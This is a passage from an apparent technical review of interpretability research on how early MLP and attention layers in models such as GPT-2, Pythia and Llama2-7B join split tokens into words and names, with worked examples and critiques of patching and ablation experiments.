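In GPT-2 Medium, McDougall and colleagues applied their attention test to every head, again with effective embeddings as keys. Two heads stood out, and both are among the three that most strongly lower the right name's score on the indirect-object task. Lepori and colleagues found a difference in GPT-2 Medium, where removing the neurons for singular and plural did the most damage in MLP1 and MLP0. Removing random neurons did less harm in MLP1 than in MLP0, so the MLP1 result is more specific to the singular and plural neurons. In the larger model, more than one layer may help extend the token embedding.

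Unlike GPT-2, Pythia has separate tables and parallel blocks. With parallel blocks, MLP0's output in a normal run is exactly $e(t)$, so no ablation is needed to get it. Successor heads in Pythia work from this output, but McDougall and colleagues found weaker suppression of repeated words in Pythia than in GPT-2. Because the models differ in both tables and blocks, comparing them can't show whether either difference explains the weaker suppression.

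Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including Llama-2, so their single path through MLP0 isn't unique to GPT-2. But no head in GPT-2 Large met their criterion, so the path isn't universal. They didn't set out to compare MLP0's output with the raw embedding, and a successor head might be able to use both.

The Llama-2-7B result fits least well. Lan and colleagues repeated their search on that model with plain sequences and found that it needed most of its 32 MLPs, whereas two had stood out in GPT-2 small. MLP0 may still rework the embedding in Llama-2, but this experiment gives no reason to single it out. Llama-2, from 2023, is also the newest model in these studies.

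### How much context MLP0 uses

In a sequential model, the effective embedding is an approximation because it leaves out what the first attention block adds before MLP0 runs. Three findings from GPT-2 small give indirect evidence of how good the approximation is.

Hanna and colleagues looked for attention heads that MLP0 depends on when it processes the "32" in "1732" and found none. This is weak evidence that MLP0 ignores context, because they replaced activations with those from a sentence in which only the last two digits of the first year were different, "1701" instead of "1732". The preceding "17" was the same in both, so any information that attention brought from it was also nearly the same, and swapping it would change little even if MLP0 used it. The result shows that MLP0 gets the digits "32" directly from the embedding, but not whether it also uses the "17".

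The first attention block matters for some inputs. When Lan and colleagues removed one of its heads, the model lost 91.90 percent of its score difference on number words but only 4.60 percent on numerals. This head may act through MLP0 or bypass it, and it may attend to earlier tokens or mostly to the current one, in which case it adds little or no context. Kamoda and colleagues studied this block for signs of detokenization. Its inputs contain only tokens and positions, so any information it passes to MLP0 about the preceding fragments is limited to which fragments they are and where they stand.

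The third finding comes from the head that suppresses repeated words. Its weights, applied to the effective embedding, predict that for 84.70 percent of the vocabulary, a token the head attends to will be among the ten it suppresses most. In real text, where the stream contains context from many layers, this happened in 78.24 percent of cases where the head attended strongly to a token. The first figure counts vocabulary entries and the second counts occurrences, but they are close enough to suggest that a vector without context predicts this head's behaviour fairly well.

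In 42 percent of cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed, but the head suppressed another token even more, usually a variant of the same word. Some of these cases involve split words. "Berkeley" without a space in front becomes "Ber" and "keley", and when the head attended to "keley", the token it suppressed most was the whole word " Berkeley". The effective embedding could explain this too. If "keley" almost never follows anything but "Ber", MLP0 can write the vector for the whole word from "keley" alone. This is impossible for "tarian", because $e(\text{tarian})$ is the same in "Libertarian" as in any other word that ends in that token.

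## Early MLPs as detectors of words and names

A stronger view of early MLPs is that they recognise combinations of tokens as well as extending the embeddings of single tokens. Once attention has copied information about "Liber" to "tarian", some neurons respond to the pair and write a vector for the whole word. Most of the evidence for this view comes from MLPs after the first one, MLP0.

### Neurons for split words

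Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, introduced the term "detokenization" while trying to build MLPs whose neurons people could interpret. In ordinary language models, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. To discourage this, they replaced the GELU with a function that multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight within the layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x).$$

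The activation function turns inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 into roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. It turns four inputs of 1 into ¼ each. It therefore shrinks a feature that the model spreads over many neurons but preserves one that has its own neuron. With an extra normalization step, models using this function predicted text about as well as ordinary ones, though the extra step may also have allowed them to spread features over many neurons again.

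The researchers then judged 60 neurons from each model by the text that activated them most, without knowing which model a neuron came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible single explanation for about 60 percent of SoLU neurons, compared with 35 percent in ordinary models. They later lost confidence in this measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and others when it fires weakly.

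In the early layers of the larger models, many neurons responded to compound words or to words of several tokens. One fired on the "ing" of "Trending", which the tokenizer had split into "Trend" and "ing". Other early neurons responded to one token in a particular context. Three fired on "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English. These neurons separate the meanings of a token rather than join fragments. An embedding without context has to merge such meanings, as with the numeral and the letter "V". Near the output, some neurons did the reverse of detokenization. One fired on "st" and raised the score of "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers" piece by piece.

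Elhage and colleagues presented these examples as informal exploration. They had made almost no progress in understanding early neurons in ordinary models, so the examples might partly reflect the new activation function. Also, a neuron that fires on "Trending" shows that the model has detected the word, but an intervention is needed to show that later layers use the result.

### Why adding the tokens isn't enough

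The earlier neuron for "Libertarian", with its offset of −1.5, works only if attention copies enough of the first fragment. If a head copies "Liber" at 0.8 of full strength, the neuron's output falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and at half strength or less it is 0. The head also has to write the copied fragment in a different direction from the current token, or the neuron's output would not depend on which fragment came first.

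A nonlinear step is necessary because some facts about pairs can't come from adding a score for each token. Take the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and suppose that Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan don't play basketball. Let a model give each first name a score $f$ and each last name a score $g$, and answer "basketball" when the sum exceeds a threshold $\theta$. It then needs

$$f(\text{Michael}) + g(\text{Jordan}) > \theta, \qquad f(\text{Tim}) + g(\text{Duncan}) > \theta,$$

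$$f(\text{Michael}) + g(\text{Duncan}) \le \theta, \qquad f(\text{Tim}) + g(\text{Jordan}) \le \theta.$$

The two inequalities in the top line add up to a total of more than $2\theta$ for the four scores, but the two in the bottom line add up to at most $2\theta$ for the same scores, so no choice of scores can satisfy all four inequalities. Giving the vectors more dimensions doesn't help, because a linear classifier applied to the sum of two vectors still reduces each vector to one number.

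The proof also limits what one neuron can do, since a neuron adds up its inputs before applying its nonlinearity. A neuron that reads the two names directly and fires for both players must also fire for at least one of the swapped names. Two neurons solve the problem if each detects one player and both write "basketball". However, the proof assumes fixed attention weights, and a head whose weights depend on both tokens can detect some pairs without an MLP.

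### Why many neurons share a word

A model can't give every pair of tokens its own neuron. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, while the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, has about 12,000 neurons. Most pairs never occur, but the number of useful words, names and phrases is still very large. A model can represent more features than it has neurons through superposition, in which each neuron responds to several features and each feature activates several neurons.

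Suppose three neurons each have an offset of −1.5. The first has weights of 1 on "social" and "prime" as the previous token and on "security" and "factors" as the current one. It outputs 0.5 for "social security" and "prime factors", but also for "social factors" and "prime security". The second neuron combines "social security" with "machine learning" in the same way, and the third combines it with "free trade". "Social security" activates all three neurons, and their outputs add up to 1.5, while no other pair gets more than 0.5. A later neuron that adds these outputs and has a threshold of 1 can identify the phrase, which none of the three could do alone.

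*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) found this kind of arrangement in trained models using sparse probes, which are classifiers that predict a property of the text from at most $k$ neurons. An ordinary probe can combine thousands of neurons and may learn a property that no part of the model represents separately. With $k = 1$, the probe works only if a single neuron tracks the property.

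One study tested 21 compound words whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security" and "prime factors". The contrasting examples paired one of the two words with a different word, so a neuron that responded to "security" regardless of the word before it would fail to tell them apart. For each compound, the study found many individual neurons that almost perfectly separated it from the contrasting examples.

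On a larger body of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Looking only at its strongest activations would have been misleading, because 16 of the top 20 in 10 billion tokens of training text were on the "he" of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Gurnee and colleagues added the activations of three such neurons from one layer, and the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other token combinations they observed. They argue that word detection suits superposition because only one two-token combination can end at a given position. If "social security" ends there, "prime factors" doesn't, so the two features can share neurons without both being active at once.

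The weights of early layers also fit this account. A neuron that responds to pairs of tokens but ignores single ones needs large input weights and a negative offset, as in the examples above. In each Pythia model, early layers showed this combination much more strongly than later ones. The researchers left layer 0 out of the search for compound words because Pythia's parallel blocks give MLP0 only the current token.

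Probes provide limited evidence. A neuron can carry information that later layers ignore, and three neurons that together identify a phrase might each detect a different property of it. The contrasting examples and the pattern in the weights make word detection the more likely explanation, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that probing gives little insight into causes.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

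Names allow a stricter test, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone is enough to identify the basketball player. *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. The team used 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent. This probably let in some lucky guesses.

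They then simplified the model step by step and measured how often it still identified the sport. They found that a head in layer 16 reads the sport from the last token of the name, so they replaced everything from that layer on with a linear classifier built from the head's weights. Next they removed the text before the name and, from layer 2 on, replaced each attention block's output with that block's average output.

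| Version of the model | Correct sport |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100% (by selection) |
| Linear read-out from the last name token | 98% |
| Also without earlier text or attention from layer 2 on | up to 94% |
| The same, but reading the sport after layer 6 | 85% |

The last version uses only the five MLPs in layers 2 to 6 for the lookup. For athletes with a two-token name, the team also simplified the earlier layers by freezing the attention patterns and removing MLP1. The input to MLP2 was then the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the last name. MLP0 contributed to these vectors, but only as an extension of each token's embedding. This version was right for 86 percent of athletes in a filtered set.

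By the proof above, a linear classifier can't recover every sport from such a sum. A probe trained directly on the summed vectors was right about 50 percent of the time. It probably beat the 33 percent expected from random guessing because some athletes have distinctive names. With attention removed, the rest of the improvement had to come from the five MLPs, apart from whatever normalization contributed. This is strong evidence that early MLPs can look up a name once attention has brought its parts together. The full model may also use other mechanisms, since the simplified model lost some accuracy.

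### The search for a mechanism

The team's simplest hypothesis for how the five MLPs did this was that individual neurons detect some athletes' names directly from the tokens and output everything the model has stored about those athletes. Each neuron would also respond to some wrong combinations of tokens, but these errors would cancel out across many neurons, as in the "social security" example.

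Google DeepMind's experiments contradicted this hypothesis. Cutting the connections between the five MLPs substantially reduced performance, especially the connections from MLP2. If every neuron read the name directly, the MLPs would not need one another's outputs. The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team measured how removing each neuron affected the model's answers on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects were almost uncorrelated between facts, except for two whose answers were both years.

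A third test measured where the model combines the two names. For a neuron with activation $E$, the team calculated

$$E(\text{both}) - E(\text{first only}) - E(\text{last only}) + E(\text{neither}).$$

This is zero if the neuron only adds the contributions of the two names. For the neuron with an offset of −1.5, the values before the nonlinearity are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so the result is 0. After a ReLU they are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, so the result is 0.5. This change shows that the neuron itself detects the pair. In Pythia, neurons that detected the pair themselves and wrote directly to the head in layer 16 accounted for a median of only 23 percent of the total effect. Much of the rest apparently came through neurons that used pairs detected in earlier MLPs.

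Under the alternative hypothesis, early MLPs would first give each name its own code, unrelated to the codes of other names that share a token, and later MLPs would map the codes to sports. Some evidence supports the first stage. If an MLP were linear, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same total as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. On a scale where 0 percent means these totals are equal and 100 percent means the outputs for the original and swapped names are unrelated, most of the MLPs scored 60 to 70 percent. MLPs with random weights scored only 20 to 40 percent.

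But a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the sport rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. If the early MLPs only assigned codes, the probe should have found nothing about the sport until the lookup began. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, so they already depended on knowledge of particular people. The MLPs might still mix coding and lookup, but the team found this very hard to test.

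The researchers found one fairly readable neuron, in layer 5, which was more active for baseball players. Replacing its activation with the average raised the loss on these players from 0.167 to 0.284, which lowers the typical probability of the right answer from about 85 to 75 percent. But the neuron also fired on the "External" of "External Links" in Wikipedia articles. They thought they had "mostly failed" to reverse-engineer the lookup. The experiment therefore shows which layers perform the lookup much more clearly than how their neurons do it.

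### The MLP as a key-value memory

An influential 2021 paper by Geva, Schuster and colleagues describes such lookups in another way, calling each neuron's input weights a key and its output weights a value. The neuron for "Libertarian" has a key that matches "Liber" followed by "tarian", and its value could be a vector for the whole word. Many keys can match to different degrees, and the MLP adds up their values, whereas a dictionary returns a single entry. The same description works for gated MLPs. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* that Geva and colleagues also found more semantic features in later layers. This fits the idea that early layers deal more with particular words and later ones with topics.

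*From Tokens to Words* applied the key-value description to detokenization. It hypothesizes that a model has an inner lexicon, a store of words beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary, and retrieves these words from its MLPs. The lexicon need not have one entry per word, since several values can combine to form a word and more than one layer can store the same word.

To look for retrieval, the researchers misspelled words that normally have their own token, which made the tokenizer split them. At each layer of Llama2-7B, they compared the MLP's output at the last fragment with every vector in the embedding table. For 70 percent of words, the correctly spelled word was the closest match in at least one layer, though the figure in the paper's introduction is 85 percent. The correct word appeared in the MLP outputs a few layers before it became the closest match to the residual stream.

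This order is consistent with the MLPs retrieving the word, but it is weak evidence that they do so alone. The residual stream also contains the fragment's own embedding and everything earlier blocks wrote, so a new word has to outweigh all of that before it becomes the closest match. The word would therefore tend to appear in the output of any block that writes it before it appears in the stream. Comparing MLP outputs with attention outputs would be more informative.

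Ablation gives stronger evidence. The researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removed the MLP outputs at "ing" that matched the whole word. These came from about 5 percent of layers, or one or two of the model's 32. The stream then matched the whole word in 18 percent of cases, down from 85 percent. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. Part of the drop is unsurprising, because the experiment removed the outputs closest to "eating" and then measured how close the stream was to that word.

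A test on capital cities avoids this problem because it measures the model's answers. Llama2-7B named the capital for 95 percent of countries whose name was one token, and for 88 percent after the researchers split the name into multiple tokens. Removing random MLP outputs lowered the 88 percent to 74 percent, and removing the outputs that matched the country's name lowered it to 41 percent. The additional 33-point drop suggests that the model uses these matching outputs to identify the country.

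The lexicon also seems to include words that have no token of their own. The researchers took the vector at the last fragment of such a word, inserted it into a prompt, and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in up to 64 percent of cases. For 77.4 percent of words, it succeeded with a vector from at least one layer. The other words may not be in the lexicon, or the model may represent them in a form that this prompt can't recover.

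Another experiment tested whether the model distinguishes real words from shuffled fragments. A classifier that compared the last fragment's vector with its nearest neighbours was right 89 percent of the time at layer 13. At the second-to-last fragment, its best accuracy was 61 percent, so the model's distinction between words and shuffled fragments depends on the word being complete, not just on its fragments often occurring together.

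### Adding facts to a name

Meng et al. (2022) and Geva et al. (2023) found that MLPs add associated information to the vector of a person, place or other entity. Researchers often call this subject enrichment. For example, at the last token of "Space Needle", the model could add that the tower is in Seattle before any question about its location appears. *From Tokens to Words* extends this idea by suggesting that MLPs also add a representation of the word itself.

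The athlete experiment gives some support to enrichment. In a prompt such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the question comes after the name, and attention only reads from the current and earlier tokens, so the information at "Jordan" can't depend on the question. The original prompts included an earlier example about golf, which could have signalled that sports mattered, but the classifier was only slightly less accurate at identifying the sport when Google DeepMind gave the model just a name.

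This also makes it hard to distinguish joining the tokens of a name from recalling facts about the person. If an MLP writes "basketball" as soon as it detects "Michael Jordan", the model may never form a vector that only identifies him. The low correlation between the neurons for different facts suggests that the model looks up at least some facts separately.

Mechanisms other than enrichment can also contribute to a correct answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the right answer. A correct answer alone therefore doesn't show that an early MLP retrieved the fact.

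### How readable MLP neurons are

More recent work has re-examined whether people can interpret individual neurons. Ye and colleagues compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks trained to break a model's activations into simpler parts. In a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, they asked a language model to describe when each neuron or feature was active and then to predict its activity on new text. The predictions scored 0.710 for neurons and 0.782 for SAE features, but neurons in a model with random weights scored 0.679, only about 0.1 below the SAE features.

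One human annotator judged 50 neurons and 50 SAE features from the same layer, with similar results. The annotator looked at the ten texts that most activated each one, without knowing whether it was a neuron or a feature. Of the neurons, 6 responded to surface patterns such as a particular word, 8 to broader concepts, and 36 to nothing recognisable. For SAE features, the numbers were 6, 9 and 35. So the similarity in the paper's title doesn't mean that most neurons are easy to interpret.

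Neurons can still be useful units for tracing a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. When they replaced the activations of all but about 200 neurons with their averages, the remaining neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. This circuit was as small as those built from SAE features. Earlier studies had found much larger circuits, partly because they measured the MLP's output after $W_{\text{out}}$ had mixed the neurons together. Measuring neurons before this step made circuits about 100 times smaller.

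Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations. This makes the neuron-level approach more promising than it seemed from the athlete study, but the tasks differ. Subject-verb agreement only requires distinguishing singular from plural, while the athlete lookup requires a separate answer for each of 1,500 names. Neurons in a small circuit may also have other functions. The few neurons that together detected "social security" well each responded to many other phrases too.

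How MLPs store facts is less clear. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) still describe the mechanisms as unknown, and they instead build MLPs that store chosen key-value pairs. Their construction shows that an MLP can store such pairs, but a trained model may store its words and names differently.

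## How attention and the MLP divide the work of detokenization

Only attention can bring information about "Liber" to the position of "tarian", but it is less clear how much else attention does. The heads might only copy the first fragment, and an MLP might then combine the two fragments into a word. Or the heads might do part of the combining, since the weight a head gives to "Liber" can depend on both tokens.

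### Fragment pairs in GPT-2's attention weights

Kamoda and colleagues analysed the first attention block of GPT-2 small from its weights, without running the model on any text. With $e$ for the token vector, $p$ for the position vector and $\sigma$ for the spread by which layer normalization divides their sum, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in each head splits into six terms:

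$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top e_j + b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

The vector $b$ comes from a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query. The first term, $e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j$, measures the affinity between two tokens regardless of their positions. In head 4, when the current token is "tarian", "Liber" has the highest affinity of all 50,257 vocabulary entries. In head 7, the top two entries for "iens" are " sap" and "Al", which form " sapiens" and "Aliens".

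To test this beyond a few examples, the researchers checked whether the tokens with the highest affinity are those that most often come right before the current token in ordinary text. They measured this with AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Head 7 scored 0.88 on average and head 11 scored 0.81. Head 1 scored 0.40, because it has the highest affinity for earlier copies of the current token.

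Two of the position terms together concentrate attention on the last few tokens. The term $b^\top p_j$ rises steadily towards the current position, while $p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j$ oscillates but is also high close by. Head 7 also concentrated its attention on the last few tokens in real text. So it gives most weight to a token that is close to the current one and often appears with it, as "Liber" does with "tarian".

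The same head also links " Peter" to " Jackson" and " sodium" to " chloride", so it responds to common phrases as well as split words. Kamoda and colleagues point out that a model should switch this attention off for words that are already whole, but they leave open how GPT-2 does so. Their analysis covers only which tokens the heads attend to, not what the heads copy from "Liber" or whether MLP0 uses it.

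### Heads that collect fragments

A study of a larger model measured how much each head contributes. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, used the fact that the stream after a block is a sum of vectors, $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$. They scored each vector by how close it is to the total:

$$\text{proximity}(z_k) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_k \rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector's importance is its share of all the proximities. If $z_1 = (3, 1)$ and $z_2 = (1, 0)$, the proximities are 4 and 1, so the importances are 80 and 20 percent.

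They ran Llama2-7B on 1,000 sentences of web text and found what they call subword merging heads in its lower layers. Such a head takes most of its input from earlier fragments of the same word when it processes a later fragment, and it contributes almost nothing at the word's first fragment. These heads were among the most important in their layers.

The definition excludes heads that always attend to the previous token, although such a head also moves information from "Liber" to "tarian". The number of heads that help with two-token words may therefore be higher. *From Tokens to Words* reports that in the early layers of Llama2-7B, the last token of a two-token word attends more to the token before it than a single-token word does. In later layers, this attention falls by up to 90 percent.

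Both results are consistent with early heads gathering the fragments. But importance here measures the size and direction of what a head writes, which later layers may not use. By the same measure, MLPs were also more important in the lower layers than in most later ones, so the comparison doesn't favour attention.

### Token erasure

If attention only added a copy of "Star" to the stream at "Wars", "Star" should be easy to find there. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested this with linear probes in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained probes for every layer of Llama2-7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token or a nearby one from the vector at a single position. They compared the last tokens of names with other tokens in 5,063 prompts that Llama2-7B had answered correctly.

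At the last token of a name, but not at other tokens, the probes' accuracy for both the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. The same happened with about 80,000 split words from Wikipedia. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure and place it around layer 10. They suggest that a representation of the whole word or name overwrites the parts.

Two findings count against the explanation that the probes were trained on too few names. The drop was much smaller for the first and middle tokens of the same names. Also, most of the test sequences, whether from names or not, never occurred in the probes' training text, and the effect remained after the researchers removed the few common ones.

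Erasure is a less reliable way to list the words a model has learned. Feucht and colleagues searched 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences with a strong erasure effect. In Llama2-7B, 44.9 percent of the sequences they found were split words or names, but they found less than 2 percent of the split words in the articles. In Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5 percent of the sequences were split words or names, and many others were longer phrases.

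Token erasure is evidence that the model joins tokens into words, but it doesn't show whether attention or the MLP is responsible, since both can cancel information in the residual stream. A linear probe can also fail when the information is still present but not linearly decodable.

### Pairs of words that share a fragment

Busigin and Pinter designed an experiment to separate the roles of attention and the MLP. They measured canonicity, the similarity between a split word and the intact word, at layer 30 of Llama2-7B, where it tracked the model's next-token predictions most closely. They then looked for pairs of split words that share one fragment but differ in canonicity by at least 0.30, meaning the model joins one word well and the other badly.

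In 6,409 of these pairs, the words share their last token. One such pair is "po" + "or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48). The stream at "or" starts out the same in both runs, so any later difference at that position must come from what attention brings from "po" or "err".

In another 6,254 pairs, the words share their first token, as in "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). The stream at "fo" is the same in both runs because "fo" can't attend to later tokens. Attention therefore has the same information to copy from "fo", and the difference must come from how the model processes the second fragment.

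The researchers copied one block's output at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed one. They then measured how similar the final vector was to the successful word, for example to "folder" in a run on "food". With $c$ for this similarity, the result is the share of the gap that the patch closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}.$$

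In the pairs that share their last token, copying the output of layer 1 attention raised the similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, which closed 53 percent of the gap to the 0.91 in the successful runs. No patch before layer 1 had any effect, and attention patches in later layers had little. In the pairs that share their first token, the same patch closed only 1 percent of the gap, while copying MLP1's output closed 53 percent.

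The two values of 53 percent come from different sets of pairs and aren't shares of the same task. The attention result also includes some of MLP1's effect. Each block in Llama2-7B runs attention before the MLP, so when the researchers replaced the attention output at "or", MLP1 received the changed residual stream and could respond to "po" instead of "err". To measure attention's effect alone, one would have to hold MLP1's output at its original value during the patch.

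The 1 percent result shows that the layer 1 attention output doesn't explain why "fo" + "lder" succeeds while "fo" + "od" fails. It doesn't show that attention is unnecessary for "folder", because the patch replaced the attention output with a nearly identical one. The outputs in the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens.

### Controls for the patches

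To test whether a patch helps just because it comes from a successful run, Busigin and Pinter copied the same block's output from an unrelated word. This closed 8 percent of the gap for attention and 12 percent for MLP1, so most of the effect depends on the particular word.

The patches also changed the model's predictions. With the attention patch, the model's most likely next token matched that of the intact successful word in 27.6 percent of cases, up from 3.5 percent. The MLP1 patch raised the match rate from 1.9 to 26.8 percent. Successful runs matched in 60 to 64 percent of cases, so each patch recovered about 40 percent of the difference.

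Layer 1 attention might have a similar effect on any two neighbouring words, so the researchers tested 1,000 two-word sequences, in pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". These sequences have no single-token version to compare with, so the researchers measured similarity to the run that supplied the patch. The attention patch closed 6.2 percent of the gap for ordinary words and 50.8 percent for split words. A harder test would use phrases such as "prime factors", whose meaning also depends on both parts.

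### What the attention heads deliver

Most of the attention effect came from three of the 32 heads in layer 1. Copying the output of head 27 alone closed 17 percent of the gap, and copying heads 24 and 28 together closed 7 percent. Copying all three closed 39 percent, more than the sum of the separate results, so later layers respond to their combined output.

The researchers also copied each part of the attention computation separately. Nearly all the effect came from the values, the content that heads move from the first fragment. Copying queries, keys or attention patterns made almost no difference. In "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", the heads apparently attend to the first fragment about equally but move different content from it.

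This is evidence against the idea that attention weights identify the pair, but it isn't conclusive, because both sequences are split words. If a head attended strongly to the first fragment of every split word but not to ordinary neighbouring words, its pattern would be nearly the same in both runs, and patching would not reveal this difference. *From Tokens to Words* reports higher attention to earlier fragments, which suggests that attention does differ between split words and ordinary neighbouring words.

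The output of the three heads had an average cosine similarity of 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so the alignment is small but probably not due to chance. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention sends a weak signal about the first fragment rather than a finished word. However, this measurement would not detect the word if a head represented it in a direction unlike its input embedding.

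### What the MLP1 patch carries

The researchers copied MLP1's output from "fo" + "lder" into "fo" + "od", but this doesn't establish that MLP1 joins the tokens. The copied output could have contained a representation of "folder", or it could have contained mainly the identity of "lder". In the second case, later layers could have read "fo" from its own position and joined the two. Both explanations predict a final vector closer to "folder".

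The unrelated-word control can't distinguish them, because an unrelated word such as "ta" + "ble" differs from "folder" in both fragments. The pairs that share their last token come closer to distinguishing them. Both runs in such a pair have the same second token, so an MLP patch can't work by changing that token's identity. The largest MLP effect in these pairs was 28 percent, in layer 2, and MLP1's was smaller. MLPs therefore carry some information beyond the identity of the second token, but as Busigin and Pinter acknowledge, part of it may be information about the first token that attention had already delivered.

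Another result makes the identity explanation less likely. In the pairs that share their first token, only the MLP1 patch led to meaningful reconstruction of the successful word. MLP0's output at "lder" also depends on which token is there, so if token identity were enough, copying that output should have helped too. This argument isn't decisive either, because the original embedding of "od" remained in the residual stream and could have conflicted with the patch.

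A more direct test would copy MLP1's output from "ho" + "lder" into "fo" + "od". If the final vector moved towards "folder" as much as before, the patch would mainly carry information about "lder". If it moved towards "holder", MLP1's output would already depend on the combination.

Ablation shows that the early MLPs matter, whichever explanation is right. Zero-ablating MLP1 lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP. Removing MLP0's output had a similar effect, while removing any single MLP after layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93.

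Joining fragments apparently doesn't explain the MLP0 result in Llama2-7B, because any information about the first fragment that attention moved in layer 0 didn't affect the outcome. MLP0 may instead prepare each fragment's embedding for MLP1, as the effective-embedding account of GPT-2 suggests, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

### A smooth response doesn't rule out lookup

Busigin and Pinter also used MLP1 to test the key-value account, in which neurons detect a word and write a stored vector for it. They multiplied MLP1's output by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$, then declined. They saw no sudden step, so they concluded that MLP1 doesn't retrieve words by discrete lookup.

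This doesn't follow, because the scaling happens after the neurons have responded. If $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and $v_k$ its output vector, the stream after MLP1 is

$$x + \alpha \sum_k a_k v_k .$$

Changing $\alpha$ does not change any $a_k$. If a single neuron had detected the word and written its stored vector, the scaling would change only the length of that vector.

A two-dimensional example gives the same shape of curve. Let the stream before MLP1 be $(1, 0)$, and let one neuron write $(0, 1)$ when it recognises the word, so that the correct result is $(1, 1)$. The cosine similarity with the correct result is then

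$$\frac{1 + \alpha}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}} .$$

This is 0.71 at $\alpha = 0$, 0.95 at 0.5, 1 at 1, and 0.86 at 4. The response is smooth and peaks at $\alpha = 1$, even though the model in this example looks up the word with a single neuron. Later layers would change the numbers in a real model, but their input would still vary smoothly with $\alpha$.

A better test would vary the signal attention delivers to MLP1 and record how individual neurons respond. A neuron like the earlier one for "Libertarian" outputs nothing until attention copies enough of "Liber", but canonicity might still change gradually if many neurons had different thresholds. Even gradual neuron responses wouldn't contradict the key-value account, which allows partial matches and several values per word.

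### Relays in longer words

For words of three to six tokens, Busigin and Pinter used pairs that differ only in the first fragment, such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". At each layer, they copied the whole residual stream at the last fragment from the successful run. This closed 80 percent of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. Going from two tokens to three added about three layers, and each further token added less than one.

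In three-token words, the patch also took effect earlier when the differing fragment was closer to the end of the word. It reached 80 percent at layer 3 when the middle fragment differed and at layer 5 when the first did.

A head at "tion" can attend directly to "ant", but the fragments between them could also pass the information along. To test this, the researchers took a successful run and replaced the stream at the middle fragments with the stream from the failed run. The middle tokens are the same in both runs, so the replacement changed only what those tokens had received from the first fragment.

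Each middle fragment mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each successive fragment. Replacing all the middle fragments at once lowered canonicity at the end of the word by up to 9 percent in three-token words and 21 percent in five-token words. In five-token words, this drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each fragment separately, so the fragments can partly compensate for one another.

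A 21 percent drop in canonicity understates the damage, because even a complete failure would leave canonicity well above zero. In the two-token pairs, the failed runs still had a similarity of about 0.43 with the wrong word. The relays show that middle fragments pass on information from earlier ones, but they don't show whether the MLPs at those middle positions have already begun to join the fragments.

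### Depth and positional encoding

Busigin and Pinter repeated the two-stage experiments on twelve models. In all twelve, attention first moved information from the earlier fragment, and the MLPs that mattered most came during or just after this transfer. The models differed greatly in how many layers the process took. For two-token words, the table shows how much of the gap was closed by copying the whole stream after layer 1, and the first layer at which copying it closed at least 80 percent.

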